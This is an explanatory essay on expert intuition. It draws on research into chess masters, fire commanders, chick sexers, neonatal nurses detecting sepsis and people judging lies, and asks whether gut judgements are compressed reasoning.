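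Both facts also show that recognition is not enough. In one case out of five the grandmaster changes his mind after more thought, and slow play is better than fast play. The psychologist Dennis Holding criticised the chunking theory and emphasised search instead, the deliberate working out of moves and replies. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* replies that his own theory lacks mechanisms that pattern recognition could supply. The two are easy to combine, because a player who searches has to start from some move and can find a promising one by recognition.

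Chase and Simon also claimed that the master now perceives quickly and unconsciously what he once worked out by "slow, conscious deductive reasoning". Their experiment did not test this, because it compared three people at a single point in time and did not follow anyone from beginner to master.

### One option at a time

In 1985 Gary Klein and two colleagues began to study people who have to decide quickly with lives at stake. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers, who had 23 years' experience on average, and collected 32 accounts of difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which the officer could have acted differently. The officers estimated that they had made 78% of these decisions in less than a minute.

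In textbook models of decision making, people listed their options, scored each one on every relevant criterion and chose the one with the highest total. Klein and colleagues doubted that anyone could do this at a fire, and guessed that officers would compare just two options. They thought this guess was radical, but it didn't depart far enough from the textbook models. In 127 of the 156 cases, the officer had recognised a familiar kind of situation and done what usually works in it. Officers had compared options in only 18 cases. Many officers did not think they had been making decisions at all.

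The researchers called their description the recognition-primed decision model. A commander arrives and recognises the fire as one of a familiar kind. He then knows what he can hope to achieve, which cues to watch and what should happen next, and a usual course of action comes to mind. If he has time, he imagines carrying it out in this place. If it works, he gives the order. If it nearly works, he adjusts it, and if he can't fix it, he turns to the next option that comes to mind. He takes the first option that is good enough, without having to ask whether it is the best. Simon had called this satisficing.

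One commander went through this sequence on a highway overpass. A semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a sign, and two of his crew had climbed out and were holding her arms and legs. He first considered the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. But she was face down, and when he imagined turning her over, he saw that it would endanger her and the crew. Fastening the harness from behind would strain her back. A rescue strap had the same drawbacks, and he could not think of another way to use it. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten from behind with a single buckle. He ordered one less than a minute after arriving.

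The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a ladder crew below. Afterwards the commander realised he should have tied a rope to her wrists. The idea had not occurred to him because rescuers no longer thought of rope as a main tool. A commander who considers one option at a time can act at any moment, but he can only choose from the options that come to mind.

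Recognition also lets a commander notice when something is wrong. A firefighter led his men into a burning house and sprayed water at what seemed to be the seat of the fire, towards the back. The water did not have the effect he expected, and he noticed that the house was becoming very hot and very quiet. He did not know what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He put his decision down to a "sixth sense", a modern version of the magical view. Klein and colleagues inferred that he had noticed a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which went together in the house fires he knew.

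Experienced officers lost their advantage when they had no familiar patterns to recognize. When a huge oil tank at a pumping station ruptured and caught fire, the local fire chiefs had never seen anything like it. They spent two days trying to work out what to do, arguing fiercely over each step, and stopped work for a third day to plan. Eventually they brought in consultants who had fought such fires and saw almost immediately what was needed.

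### What a commander can report

All of this evidence comes from people describing their own past thinking. Eleven of the 32 incidents had happened within the previous three months, but four were more than five years old. People also tend to tell interviewers what they think the interviewers want to hear. To limit this, Klein and colleagues let each officer tell the whole story before they asked anything, then went back through it and asked what he had seen and heard at each moment, not why he had acted. Their questions pushed the officers towards describing deliberate comparison, but the officers insisted that they had not compared anything.

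The counts depend heavily on the researchers. An officer who hadn't noticed any alternatives could rarely name one, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, or suggested something themselves. They didn't formally check whether two people would sort the same decision into the same category. They also didn't ask whether the decisions were correct, so the interviews describe how experienced officers decide, whether well or badly.

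Even with better interviewing, an officer could report only what he was aware of. If his brain had compared six options in half a second without his noticing, he would have told the same story. The interviews are good evidence that commanders rarely compare options deliberately, but they cannot rule out unconscious comparison. Klein and colleagues valued them mainly as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model. Kahneman and Klein report that researchers have since found the same pattern in other kinds of work, including military command and the management of offshore oil installations, and have tested the model in the laboratory.

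### What "compressed" can mean

Hodgkinson and colleagues call an expert's intuitions "compressed" analyses. The word fits several processes, which differ in what they lose. A chess master who stores a castled king and its pawns as one chunk loses nothing, because he can still put each pawn on its square. Fire commanders lose the individual cases, because hundreds of ordinary house fires have merged into a general idea of a house fire. Klein and colleagues found only three decisions in which commanders compared the current fire with a particular one they remembered, though the researchers had expected such comparisons. In each, the memory concerned a single feature of the scene. One officer, for instance, saw a billboard near a burning roof, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and moved the crowd back.

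The analyses Simon called "frozen" lose their separate steps through practice. The psychologist John Anderson called this process compilation, by analogy with translating a computer program into a form that runs faster. For example, a learner driver is told to change into second gear at ten miles an hour. At first she looks at the speedometer, remembers the rule, presses the clutch and moves the lever. After enough practice, steps that always follow one another merge into one, and she no longer has to remember the rule because it has become part of the response. On this account, her quick response comes from reasoning she once did step by step.

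But a quick response can also come from examples, without any reasoning to begin with. Weber and Lindemann argue in *From intuition to analysis* that some expert intuition is analysis that has become automatic, and some comes from associations that build up over time and were never conscious.

Klein's commanders seem to have had intuitions of both kinds. At a fire in a plastics factory, one of them walked onto the roof, felt that it was spongy and ordered his men off. Inexperienced firefighters think that all roofs feel spongy, and people learn the difference only by walking on sound roofs and weakened ones, so his intuition did not begin as an argument. At a house fire, another commander sent his hose crew in through the building, and it never occurred to him to send them round to the back, which might have been faster. When interviewers asked about this, he could explain that water from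 the back would drive the fire further into the house. He would consider it if the house was empty or not worth saving, or if neighbouring buildings were at risk.

An expert who gives reasons for a gut judgement in an interview may once have learned those reasons and acted on them until they became automatic, or he may have thought of them during the interview. Nobody can tell which from the interview alone. So whether a gut judgement is hidden reasoning depends partly on its history, which studies that compare experts with beginners at one moment do not record.

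### Answers that outlast their reasons

Researchers who study reasoning with probabilities have a more exact account of how people might store conclusions, called amortised inference. A person or a program works out an answer once, stores it, and reuses it when the same or a related question comes up, which spreads the initial work over many uses. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) presents algorithms of this kind, which do much of the computation in advance so that they can answer quickly later.

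Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, tested whether people economise in the same way. They told 146 volunteers that an enemy was trying to bribe a group of army officers. The general at the top defected with probability 0.5. Every other officer defected with probability 0.7 if his superior had defected and 0.3 if his superior had stayed loyal. Suppose a middle-ranking officer has two subordinates and both have defected. The probability of this is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if he has defected and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if he has not. Without knowing what his subordinates did, he is equally likely to have defected or stayed loyal, so the chance that he has defected is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%.

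One question was about an officer in the middle rank. People could answer a harder question, about the general, by first working out the answer to the easier one. Among volunteers who saw the easier question first, each person's answer to it helped predict their answer to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). There was no such link among those who saw the harder question first. In a second experiment, people who had already answered the easier question also sped up more on the harder one.

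A correlation of 0.28 is weak, and the participants were reusing an answer from earlier in the same short session, not from twenty years of practice. But the experiment shows people building on a stored conclusion instead of starting again, and an invented example shows how this may go wrong.

Suppose that in an old town one burning building in ten is about to collapse when the fire crew arrives. The odds of collapse are then 1 to 9. A commander watches for two cues, a soft floor and groaning beams. A soft floor is six times as common in buildings that are about to collapse as in buildings that are not, and groaning beams are three times as common. These two figures are likelihood ratios. If neither cue makes the other more likely within either group of buildings, the commander can multiply the starting odds by both:

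1:9 × 6 × 3 = 18:9 = 2:1

When both cues are present, the chance of collapse is two in three. Stopping to calculate this on a soft floor would be dangerous, so the commander remembers the result as a rule, "if both cues are present, get out".

He then takes a job in a newer town, where only one burning building in a hundred is about to collapse. The cues are as informative as they ever were, but the starting odds are now 1 to 99:

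1:99 × 6 × 3 = 18:99 = 2:11

The chance of collapse has dropped to about 15%, but the commander's response is the same, and it feels just as quick and certain. It may still be right, since 15% is a good reason to leave an empty building. If a child is missing upstairs, though, the difference between 15% and 67% could decide whether he sends someone in. If he remembered the calculation, he could put in the new figure, but he has kept only the answer and so has no reason to think that a figure needs changing. He has also forgotten that the calculation assumed the cues were independent. If the beams groan in this town only because the floor has gone soft, the groaning adds no evidence beyond the soft floor itself.

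Another commander could have arrived at the same response without calculating anything. If he had seen both cues in 54 buildings in the old town, and 36 of them had collapsed, he would have learned to get out. That response would serve him just as badly in the new town. He would have no reasoning to recover from memory or an old notebook, as the first commander might, but somebody with the fire department's records could work out the odds for him.

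Compression of this kind saves time by dropping the derivation, but it also drops any record of the conditions under which the derivation held. Simon's word "frozen" is apt because the stored answer stays as good as it was only while those conditions last. This is one reason Kahneman and Klein would trust recognition only in environments regular enough to learn.

### Do experts follow hidden rules at all?

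The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a mathematician and engineer, thought that experts do not run through rules or analyses in any form. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they described five stages of skill, which Jones and Chassy summarise. A novice learns facts and rules that take no account of context. An advanced beginner starts to use features of real situations. A competent performer sets priorities and plans, still by conscious analysis. A proficient performer sees the situation as a whole but has to think about what to do. An expert sees both the situation and what to do without analysis.

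Anderson's compilation account holds that the learner driver's rule about changing gear at ten miles an hour has become part of her response, while the Dreyfus brothers think she no longer uses it. She now changes gear later on a hill and earlier on the flat, depending on the sound of the engine and the load in the car. The rule included none of these factors. Hubert Dreyfus compared the belief in unconscious rules to the belief that cyclists who learned with training wheels must still be using invisible ones.

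This is a good argument against the idea that experts apply the beginner's rules very fast. It has less force against Simon, whose theory does not depend on those rules. In his account, a master has learned thousands of links between patterns and moves that were in no beginner's book. An outsider could write each link down as a rule ("in this kind of position, consider this move") without supposing that the master consults it, and Ryle's regress gives no reason to think the master must do so.

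Jones and Chassy object that the five stages have little experimental support. Even novices can learn artificial grammars from examples without being able to state the rules. This counts against a steady progression from explicit rules to wordless skill, though it doesn't show that experts follow hidden rules. Their more damaging objection is that experts still analyse. De Groot's masters searched for moves, and Klein's commanders imagined how a rescue would go before they ordered it. Gobet (2012), in *Concepts without intuition lose the game*, concluded that both Dreyfus and the critics who stressed rational thought had gone too far, and that chess players need both intuition and deliberate search.

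The two sides also disagree about whether experts take in a situation whole or in parts. Chase and Simon's master replaced the pieces in bursts, which suggests that he took in the position in parts. But he remembered more chunks than their theory allowed, and they suspected that he was organising them into something larger. Templates, which can cover much of a board, bring the theory closer to what the Dreyfus brothers described.

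Research on fire officers supports the brothers on one point. Klein and colleagues looked for decisions that a complete novice could safely have made by following a rule that ignored context, and found none. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" is correct, but it doesn't help someone who can't tell when that is about to happen. Peterson (2026) goes further in *Frequently Asked Questions on Expertise*, arguing that if experts could easily put their knowledge into words, anyone could follow a checklist and nobody would need expertise. That claim is too strong, because the commander who sent his hose crew in through the house explained his reasons in a few sentences, and he complained that people who should know better still sent the hose round the back.

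## Chick sexers and neonatal nurses: skills their owners could not explain

Professional chick sexers sort newly hatched chickens into males and females, reputedly without being able to say how they do it. In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey quotes one sexer on a difficult bird: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Philosophers cite chick sexers as people who know something without having reasons for it. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried to find out what the sexers were looking at.

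Egg producers want to remove male chicks as early as possible, because they eat feed, lay no eggs and keep the females away from the food. But a rooster's comb appears only about a month after hatching. In the late 1920s, people in Japan discovered how to tell the sexes apart within a day of hatching. A Japanese delegation demonstrated the method to American hatcheries in 1934, and schools for chick sexers opened in Washington State and in Petaluma, California, the same year.

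The sexer holds the chick in one hand, squeezes out its droppings and gently spreads open the cloaca, the single opening that birds use for excretion and reproduction. A bump the size of a pinhead, which sexers call the bead, sits inside. The sexer looks at it for about half a second under a bright lamp, then puts the chick in the tray for males or the tray for females. A professional can sort 1,000 chicks an hour and get more than 98% of them right.

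A psychology textbook had reprinted a set of pictures of chicks' genitals, and Irving Biederman had tried on and off for almost twenty years to see what distinguished the males from the females. He had failed, as had nearly all the other psychologists he asked. Then, in 1984, the *San Francisco Chronicle* profiled Heimer Carlson of Petaluma, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years.

Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar watched Carlson sort several hundred chicks and asked him to circle the part that mattered in each textbook picture. They noticed that the beads he circled were convex in males and flat or concave in females. They sketched the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that this was the difference.

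Carlson showed the researchers where to look, but they put the contrast into words. His agreement meets Nagel's condition for tacit knowledge, that the knower would recognise the rule. Other sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". That is most of the rule, but a beginner who hears it still doesn't know which of the many folds and lumps should be round.

The contrast suits a quick judgement because a bulge looks like a bulge from almost any angle, while the apparent length of a curve changes as the chick moves. Biederman and Shiffrar gave another example, a set of seven drawings of tanks. The three Warsaw Pact tanks had turrets with completely rounded backs, and the four NATO tanks did not. Anyone who knows this can sort all seven, but few people notice it by watching military parades on television.

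### One minute of instruction

To test the rule, Biederman and Shiffrar showed 18 pictures, nine of each sex, to 36 students and staff at two universities who knew nothing about chick sexing. These were the textbook pictures, which a poultry scientist named Canfield had first published to illustrate rare and difficult types. The volunteers sorted them by intuition and got no feedback.

The volunteers at one university then spent about a minute reading instructions to find two large cylindrical lobes near the bottom of each picture and look between their ends or slightly above them. A male's swelling would be round and full, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female's would be flattish, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. The volunteers at the other university got no instructions. Both groups then sorted the same pictures in a new order, and five professional sexers sorted them too.

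| Group | Correct on the 18 pictures | Expected score if each type came up as often as it does among real chicks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Novices without instruction, first attempt | 59.0% | not given |
| Novices without instruction, second attempt | 54.1% | not given |
| Five professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

The researchers also counted how many people in each group judged each picture correctly. Before instruction, novices and professionals mostly found different pictures hard, and the correlation between the two groups' scores was .21. After the novices had spent a minute reading the instructions, the correlation was .82, and their pattern of errors was much the same as that of people who had done the job for 18 years or more.

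The design has some weaknesses. Biederman and Shiffrar did not assign people to the two groups at random, since everyone who read the sheet was at Santa Cruz and everyone who didn't was at Buffalo. They also tested the contrast on the same 18 pictures they had studied to find it, and a rule fitted to a few pictures will usually do better on those than on new ones. This is less of a concern because "round" and "pointy" came from sexers who had learned on live birds and had never seen such pictures.

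The correlation of .82 is weaker evidence about how the professionals judge. In one picture of a female, the camera angle made the bead look convex, and all five professionals called the chick male. A picture like this could equally fool someone applying the rule or someone comparing the bead with thousands of remembered ones.

### What the rule leaves out

The professionals scored only 72% on the pictures, though they get more than 98% right at work. This was partly because the pictures overrepresented rare types. In Canfield's sample of 10,000 chicks, the two most common types made up 64% of the males and 57% of the females, and the professionals never got these wrong. Weighting the pictures by frequency raised their score to 84.1%. Biederman and Shiffrar guessed that the rest of the gap came from using still pictures. With a live chick, a sexer can vary the pressure and watch the bead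 swell and shrink.

The comparison therefore put the professionals at a disadvantage, and it doesn't show that a minute of reading can replace years of practice. Biederman and Shiffrar said that their volunteers were unlikely to match professionals in a hatchery, where the novices would also have to learn to handle the chicks.

The five professionals estimated that they had taken between six weeks and three and a half months to reach 95% accuracy. They had needed another two to six years, at about a million birds a year, to reach their best, which averaged 99.4%. The pay at one hatchery in the 1960s shows why the extra accuracy was worth the effort. The hatchery paid one cent for each chick sexed correctly and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right about 97.2% of the time to break even. A sexer would lose 80 cents per hundred chicks at 95% accuracy and earn about 78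 cents at 99.4%.

The sexers spent those extra years learning rare types. One said there were 45 for each sex, and another had heard of more than a thousand. They learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked their work, and they settled disagreements by cutting the bird open and looking at its sex organs. Biederman and Shiffrar suggested that the contour rule covers most chicks, and that sexers rely on their memory of particular types when the shape of the bead isn't clear. They proposed an album of rare types, with the important features marked, to speed up this part of the training.

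Whether the sexers' skill was made explicit depends on the test. The sexers could give some of their reasons, but not in a form that a stranger could use. Outsiders wrote a rule that largely predicted the professionals' answers, including their mistakes. The rule also made novices much better at sorting pictures, but on that hatchery's terms, 90% accuracy would have cost them about $2.60 per hundred chicks.

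Horsey thinks the sexers' inability to explain themselves is unremarkable, because most people couldn't say how they recognise a chair or a tiger either. He argues that experts rely on separate features even when they seem to take in a whole. His main evidence comes from experiments on reading. Many people who were asked whether a word named a flower and then shown "rows" said yes, because it sounds like "rose". People who recognised words purely by their overall look would be less likely to make this mistake, so readers seem to turn letters into sounds without noticing. But a chick's folds have no parts as obvious as the letters in a word, so the comparison gives only limited support.

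One of his anecdotes is closer to the sexers' case. Experienced bird-watchers often identify a distant bird by its general look, which they call its "jizz". A group of them once saw a wading bird whose jizz none of them recognised, and a crowd gathered to see it. When it came close, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail. The bird-watchers' impression of the whole bird depended on its tail, which nobody had thought to mention.

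Horsey also says that chick-sexing instructors explicitly point out the cues, but none of the professionals Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed could recall seeing a simple diagram like the ones on the instruction sheet. Schools may have differed, or the sexers may have forgotten, since all five had been doing the work for decades.

### What people can report about their own thinking

A chick's bead stays still long enough to photograph and circle, but the nurses whom Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied were responding to babies whose condition changed over hours. They worked in a neonatal intensive care unit, a ward for premature and very sick newborns, and could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. Early detection matters because a blood culture takes about two days, as Sahu, Stanly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Prediction modelling in the early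 detection of neonatal sepsis* (sepsis is the body's dangerous reaction to an infection). Kahneman and Klein report that when the researchers asked the nurses how they made these judgements, they could not at first explain.

Psychologists had already found that asking people how they reached a judgement can produce a false explanation. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. Someone asked how she remembered her mother's maiden name can only say that it came to her. People answer much more fluently when asked why they took a job or like a friend, but Nisbett and Wilson thought these explanations come from general ideas about what causes what, and are correct only when the real cause happens to be obvious.

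Nisbett and Schachter gave people electric shocks of increasing strength. Some subjects had first taken a dummy pill and been warned to expect a pounding heart, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach. Shocks cause the same symptoms, so the researchers expected these subjects to blame the pill and tolerate stronger shocks. They accepted four times as much current as subjects who could blame only the shocks. When the experimenter asked why, a typical answer was that the subject had built radios as a boy and might have got used to shocks. Only three of the twelve said they had put their symptoms down to the pill.

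A 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier provides even stronger evidence. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together in as many ways as they could. Most people missed one solution: tying a weight to one cord and setting it swinging. When they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Most said it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging through trees.

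Under persistent questioning, just under a third of the subjects mentioned the moving cord. But Maier had also shown some people a different hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which he had found helped no one. Those who saw this before the real hint all said that the twirling weight had helped them and the real hint had not.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes (1981)* objects that Nisbett and Wilson chose their evidence selectively, and that subjects may have said what they thought the experimenter wanted to hear. The shock experiment is also weak because it compares group averages, which cannot show that the pill affected any particular person, so some of the subjects who denied it may have been right. Maier's decoy is harder to dismiss, because everyone who saw both hints credited the wrong one.

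Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that people can reliably report what they are attending to and, for a short time afterwards, what they have just attended to. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head has to keep 315, the product of 7 and 45, in mind while she works out the rest, so she can report it. When she adds 3 and 4, the answer comes straight from memory and there is no step to report. Ericsson and Simon argued that earlier researchers got inaccurate reports because they asked people about things those people had never attended to, which forced them to guess.

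They also explained why experts are often poor informants. Once practice has made the steps of a task automatic, those steps no longer pass through short-term memory, so the expert cannot report them. A chick sexer who has examined millions of beads, at half a second each, can report almost nothing about any one chick.

The wording of the question matters too. "How did you do these tasks?" can lead people to theorise about their own behaviour, perhaps from what they believe is the proper way to do the tasks. Ericsson and Simon preferred questions about a particular occasion. They cited the psychologist John Flanagan, who asked pilots back from combat to recall one occasion when they had felt badly disoriented in the air and describe what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on. They also warned against suggesting the answer. Mentioning a step unprompted is better evidence of having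 taken it than saying yes when an interviewer names it.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Maier's subjects could truthfully report seeing a weight twirl on a cord, but they were wrong about its effect on them. Similarly, a nurse may be right that a baby looked grey at four o'clock but wrong that this was what worried her. Interviewers can make more use of people's reports of what they noticed than of their reports of what influenced them.

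### Interviewing nurses about particular babies

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied neonatal nurses using cognitive task analysis, in which researchers conduct structured interviews about particular past incidents and try to work out which cues the expert relied on. Klein and colleagues had questioned fire officers in a similar way. According to Kahneman and Klein, the nurses' accounts contained a range of cues and patterns. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

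These unexpected cues are the best evidence against the suspicion that the nurses were inventing plausible reasons. If they had just repeated what they were taught about infection, they would have listed the textbook signs. But they could have picked up the new cues from colleagues, so this doesn't settle whether the cues are accurate.

*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) concerns necrotising enterocolitis, a disease in which an infection kills part of a newborn's bowel and which is fatal in 20 to 40% of cases. The early signs are easy to mistake for an immature digestive system. Militello interviewed 19 nurses from three hospitals for up to two hours each. Fourteen were experienced nurses whose managers had named them as experts in assessing patients, and five had one to three years' experience in intensive care.

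Each nurse first described a case in which she had suspected the disease and been right. The interviewer drew up a timeline of the incident and went back over it with her. The interviewer also asked about a hunch that had turned out to be wrong and a case in which she had missed the early signs. Militello then divided the incidents into 117 segments, starting a new one wherever the nurse's view of the baby had changed, and recorded the cues in each. Two people separately coded a sample of the segments. They agreed well on which cues were present, but less well on what the nurse had done.

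Nursing textbooks usually gave a single list of signs without separating early ones from late ones. The interviews produced something closer to a set of rules:

- One or two early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly, vomiting or hidden blood in the stool, mean that the nurse should watch for more.
- Two or more of these together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour, less movement or more frequent pauses in breathing, mean that she should tell a doctor or the nurse in charge, who may stop the baby's feeds.
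- Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured belly or visible blood in the stool, means that she should call a doctor immediately.

A new nurse could follow most of Militello's list of signs of infection, but one item, "look of the baby", names the gut judgement without explaining it, so only an experienced nurse knows what it means.

Militello was surprised to find few differences between the experts and the less experienced nurses, and suggested that two years might be long enough to learn the strategies. The interviews may also have recorded what everyone on the ward knew and missed whatever distinguished the best nurses. With only five nurses in the less experienced group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. No one had measured how often the supposed experts were right, and their expertise was judged by their managers' opinions. Shen, Mack and Palmeri (2014), in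 *Studying real-world perceptual expertise*, warn that people's ratings of their own expertise do not always predict their performance, and call for objective measures. Chick sexers' pay provided an objective measure of their skill.

### Do the cues predict infection?

Crandall and a colleague, Gamblian, confirmed the sepsis findings with nurses at a second hospital, then created a programme to teach new nurses the early signs. Kahneman and Klein say the programme has spread widely through the nursing community. This shows that nurses in two places reported similar cues and that hospitals found the programme worth using. The original project's grant record on Grantome, a database of research funding, also describes a plan to have experienced and novice nurses evaluate a summary of the interviews. None of this tested whether the training improves the care of babies. Researchers would have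 to compare nurses who had taken it with nurses who had not, and count both the infections they caught early and the healthy babies they sent for treatment.

The healthy babies matter because interviews about successful hunches leave out most false alarms. Militello also asked each nurse about a wrong hunch, but one example per nurse cannot show how often hunches are wrong. In one study that Sahu and colleagues review, doctors identified every baby with sepsis but also suspected it in more than half of the babies without it.

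Coggins, Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Sepsis Huddles in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, come closer to a test, though they did not use Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's list. At their hospital, staff who suspected an infection held a short meeting and recorded which signs had worried them and how ill the baby seemed. The researchers studied 1,209 of these meetings, and laboratory cultures confirmed an infection in only 111 cases (9%).

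The twelve signs that staff had recorded were almost useless for telling which babies were infected. The researchers measured each sign by its AUC, the chance that it will rank a randomly chosen infected baby above a randomly chosen uninfected one, counting ties as half. The signs scored between 0.49 and 0.53, and tossing a coin would score 0.5.

All of these babies had already worried somebody, so the result shows only that the nurses' cues cannot sort babies who are already under suspicion. Coughing would likewise be a poor sign of pneumonia in a clinic that admitted only people with coughs. The cues could still be useful for deciding which babies in the whole ward to worry about.

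*Clinical correlates of a high cardiorespiratory risk score* gives some reason to think that infections in very small premature babies produce early signs that an attentive nurse could detect. It describes a formula that uses continuous records of heart rate and blood oxygen to predict which babies will have a confirmed infection within the next 24 hours. The formula's AUC was between 0.78 and 0.83 in three intensive care units. These results are not directly comparable with those of the twelve signs, because the formula covered ordinary days as well as days when someone was worried. It also predicts infections rather than nurses' judgements.

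Even a good detector would raise many false alarms, because the average risk of such an infection on any one day is only 0.25%, or one in 400. If a nurse or formula caught 80% of infections and wrongly raised the alarm on 20% of infection-free days, there would be about a hundred false alarms for each correct one.

The twelve signs may also have done so badly because the researchers tested them one at a time. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a review of studies that used incident interviews, found that nurses look for patterns of faint, ambiguous cues over time rather than relying on single cues, and keep comparing the patient's present state with an earlier one. A guide from CHOP, the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, shows why this is necessary. It lists cool hands and feet, weak pulses and slow return of colour to pressed skin as signs of one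 form of septic shock, and warm hands and feet, bounding pulses and very fast return of colour as signs of another. A beginner therefore cannot tell whether warm hands are a bad sign without knowing what else is going on and how the baby was an hour ago.

In Coggins and colleagues' study, the staff's overall impression predicted infection better than the separate signs did. The more seriously ill a baby seemed to them, the more likely it was to have an infection, even after adjusting for how premature it was and how much intensive care it was receiving. Sahu and colleagues describe a smaller study, by Goldberg and others, in which babies with a "sick appearance" had 5.7 times the odds of infection when two blood measurements were held constant. That study developed its formula on only 31 infected babies and 62 others, so the estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 29.1.

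Staff may form this impression by combining the listed signs in a way that nobody has written down, or they may be noticing something that is not on the list. Researchers could test this by recording how each sign changed from the baby's own normal state and checking whether a formula that combined the changes predicted infection as well as the staff's impression did. If adding the impression still improved the prediction, the researchers would have to go back to the nurses and ask about more babies.

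## Reading body language for signs of lying

The feeling that someone is lying is another gut judgement, and psychologists have spent decades comparing it with speakers' measured behaviour. They ask some people to lie and others to tell the truth, so they know the right answers. They film the speakers, measure what each one does, and ask strangers who is lying.

Many people expect a liar's body to give the lie away. Sigmund Freud wrote that when someone has a secret, "betrayal oozes out of him at every pore". American courts instruct jurors to consider a witness's demeanour. According to Graham's *Deception detection research*, several prominent philosophers based their accounts of when to believe other people on the assumption that liars show visible signs and are easy to catch.

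People detect lies only slightly better than chance. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Given 100 lies and 100 truths, such judges would call 86 statements lies and be right about 47 of them. People who assess honesty for a living did no better.

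### How a suspicion could be an inference

Suppose an employee explains to her manager why a parcel never arrived. She gives few details, hesitates before answering, sounds unsure, and tells a story that doesn't quite hang together. The manager feels that she is lying. On the hidden-reasoning view, he gets there in four steps:

1. He registers each sign, whether or not he pays attention to it.
2. Each sign carries some weight, because in his experience it is a little more common in lies than in truths.
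3. The weights add up to a single impression.
4. When the total is high enough, he feels suspicious. He is aware of the suspicion but not of the signs and weights behind it.

Suppose he has found that one such excuse in five is false, so the odds of a lie start at 1 to 4. If each of the four signs is 1.3 times as common in lies as in truths, one sign alone raises the chance of a lie from 20% to about 25%. All four together multiply the odds by 1.3 four times, to about 2.9 to 4, or 42%. Several signs that are each too weak to mention can therefore together justify voicing a suspicion. If someone asks him for his reasons, he may say that she wouldn't look at him, the sort of ready-made explanation Nisbett and Wilson warned about.

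Signs that share a cause add less than this, as with the fire commander's soft floor and groaning beams. A shy employee may hesitate, sound unsure and say little, and the manager then counts her shyness as three signs of lying. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that cues nearly always occur together in such combinations, which he calls demeanour, and that people respond to the combination.

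### The lens model

To find out whether people judge in anything like this way, researchers have to compare people's judgements with the cues available to them. The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed a method for this, the lens model, in the 1950s. It treats the cues as a lens through which the judge sees the truth. For example, a listener may misjudge which emotion a musician means to convey because the playing carries few cues to it, because the listener responds to the cues inconsistently, or because the listener relies on the wrong ones.

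Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, applied the model to lying. Its equation is:

accuracy = predictability of the truth × predictability of the judgement × match

All four terms are correlations.

- Accuracy is the correlation between whether people lied and how deceptive the judges thought them.
- For the predictability of the truth, researchers measure a set of cues and fit an equation that uses them to predict who is lying. The term is the correlation between these predictions and the truth.
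- For the predictability of the judgement, they fit a second equation that uses the same cues to predict the judges' verdicts. The term is the correlation between these predictions and the actual verdicts.
- The match is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is 1 if judges weight the cues in the same proportions as the best equation for catching liars, and negative if they tend to read the cues backwards.

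As with the bicycle, an equation that predicts the verdicts may not describe what goes on in the judge's head. (It can still take over the judge's job, which psychologists have tried with clinicians.)

### What people go by, and what they say they go by

Hartwig and Bond collected 153 samples of speakers and 66 cues. The table gives eight of the cues. A positive number means that people who showed more of the cue were more likely to be judged liars, or to be lying.

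| Cue | Correlation with being judged a liar | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| Seeming competent | −.59 | −.02 |
| Seeming ambivalent | .49 | .19 |
| Plausible story | −.47 | −.11 |
| Pleasant face | −.44 | −.05 |
| Amount of detail | −.37 | −.20 |
| Seeming nervous | .30 | .12 |
| Averting the gaze | .28 | .05 |
| Eye contact | −.15 | .00 |

A survey of 58 countries asked people how they can tell when someone is lying. In 51 of the countries, the most common answer concerned the eyes. But eye contact was only weakly correlated with the judgements people actually made, more weakly than most other cues. Hartwig and Bond emphasize this result, but their figure for averted gaze, .28, is slightly above the median strength of .25. People do seem to treat averted gaze as a sign of lying, but they respond more strongly to 30 other cues, including many that they rarely mention. The strongest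 cue was seeming incompetent, which had a correlation of .59 with being judged a liar.

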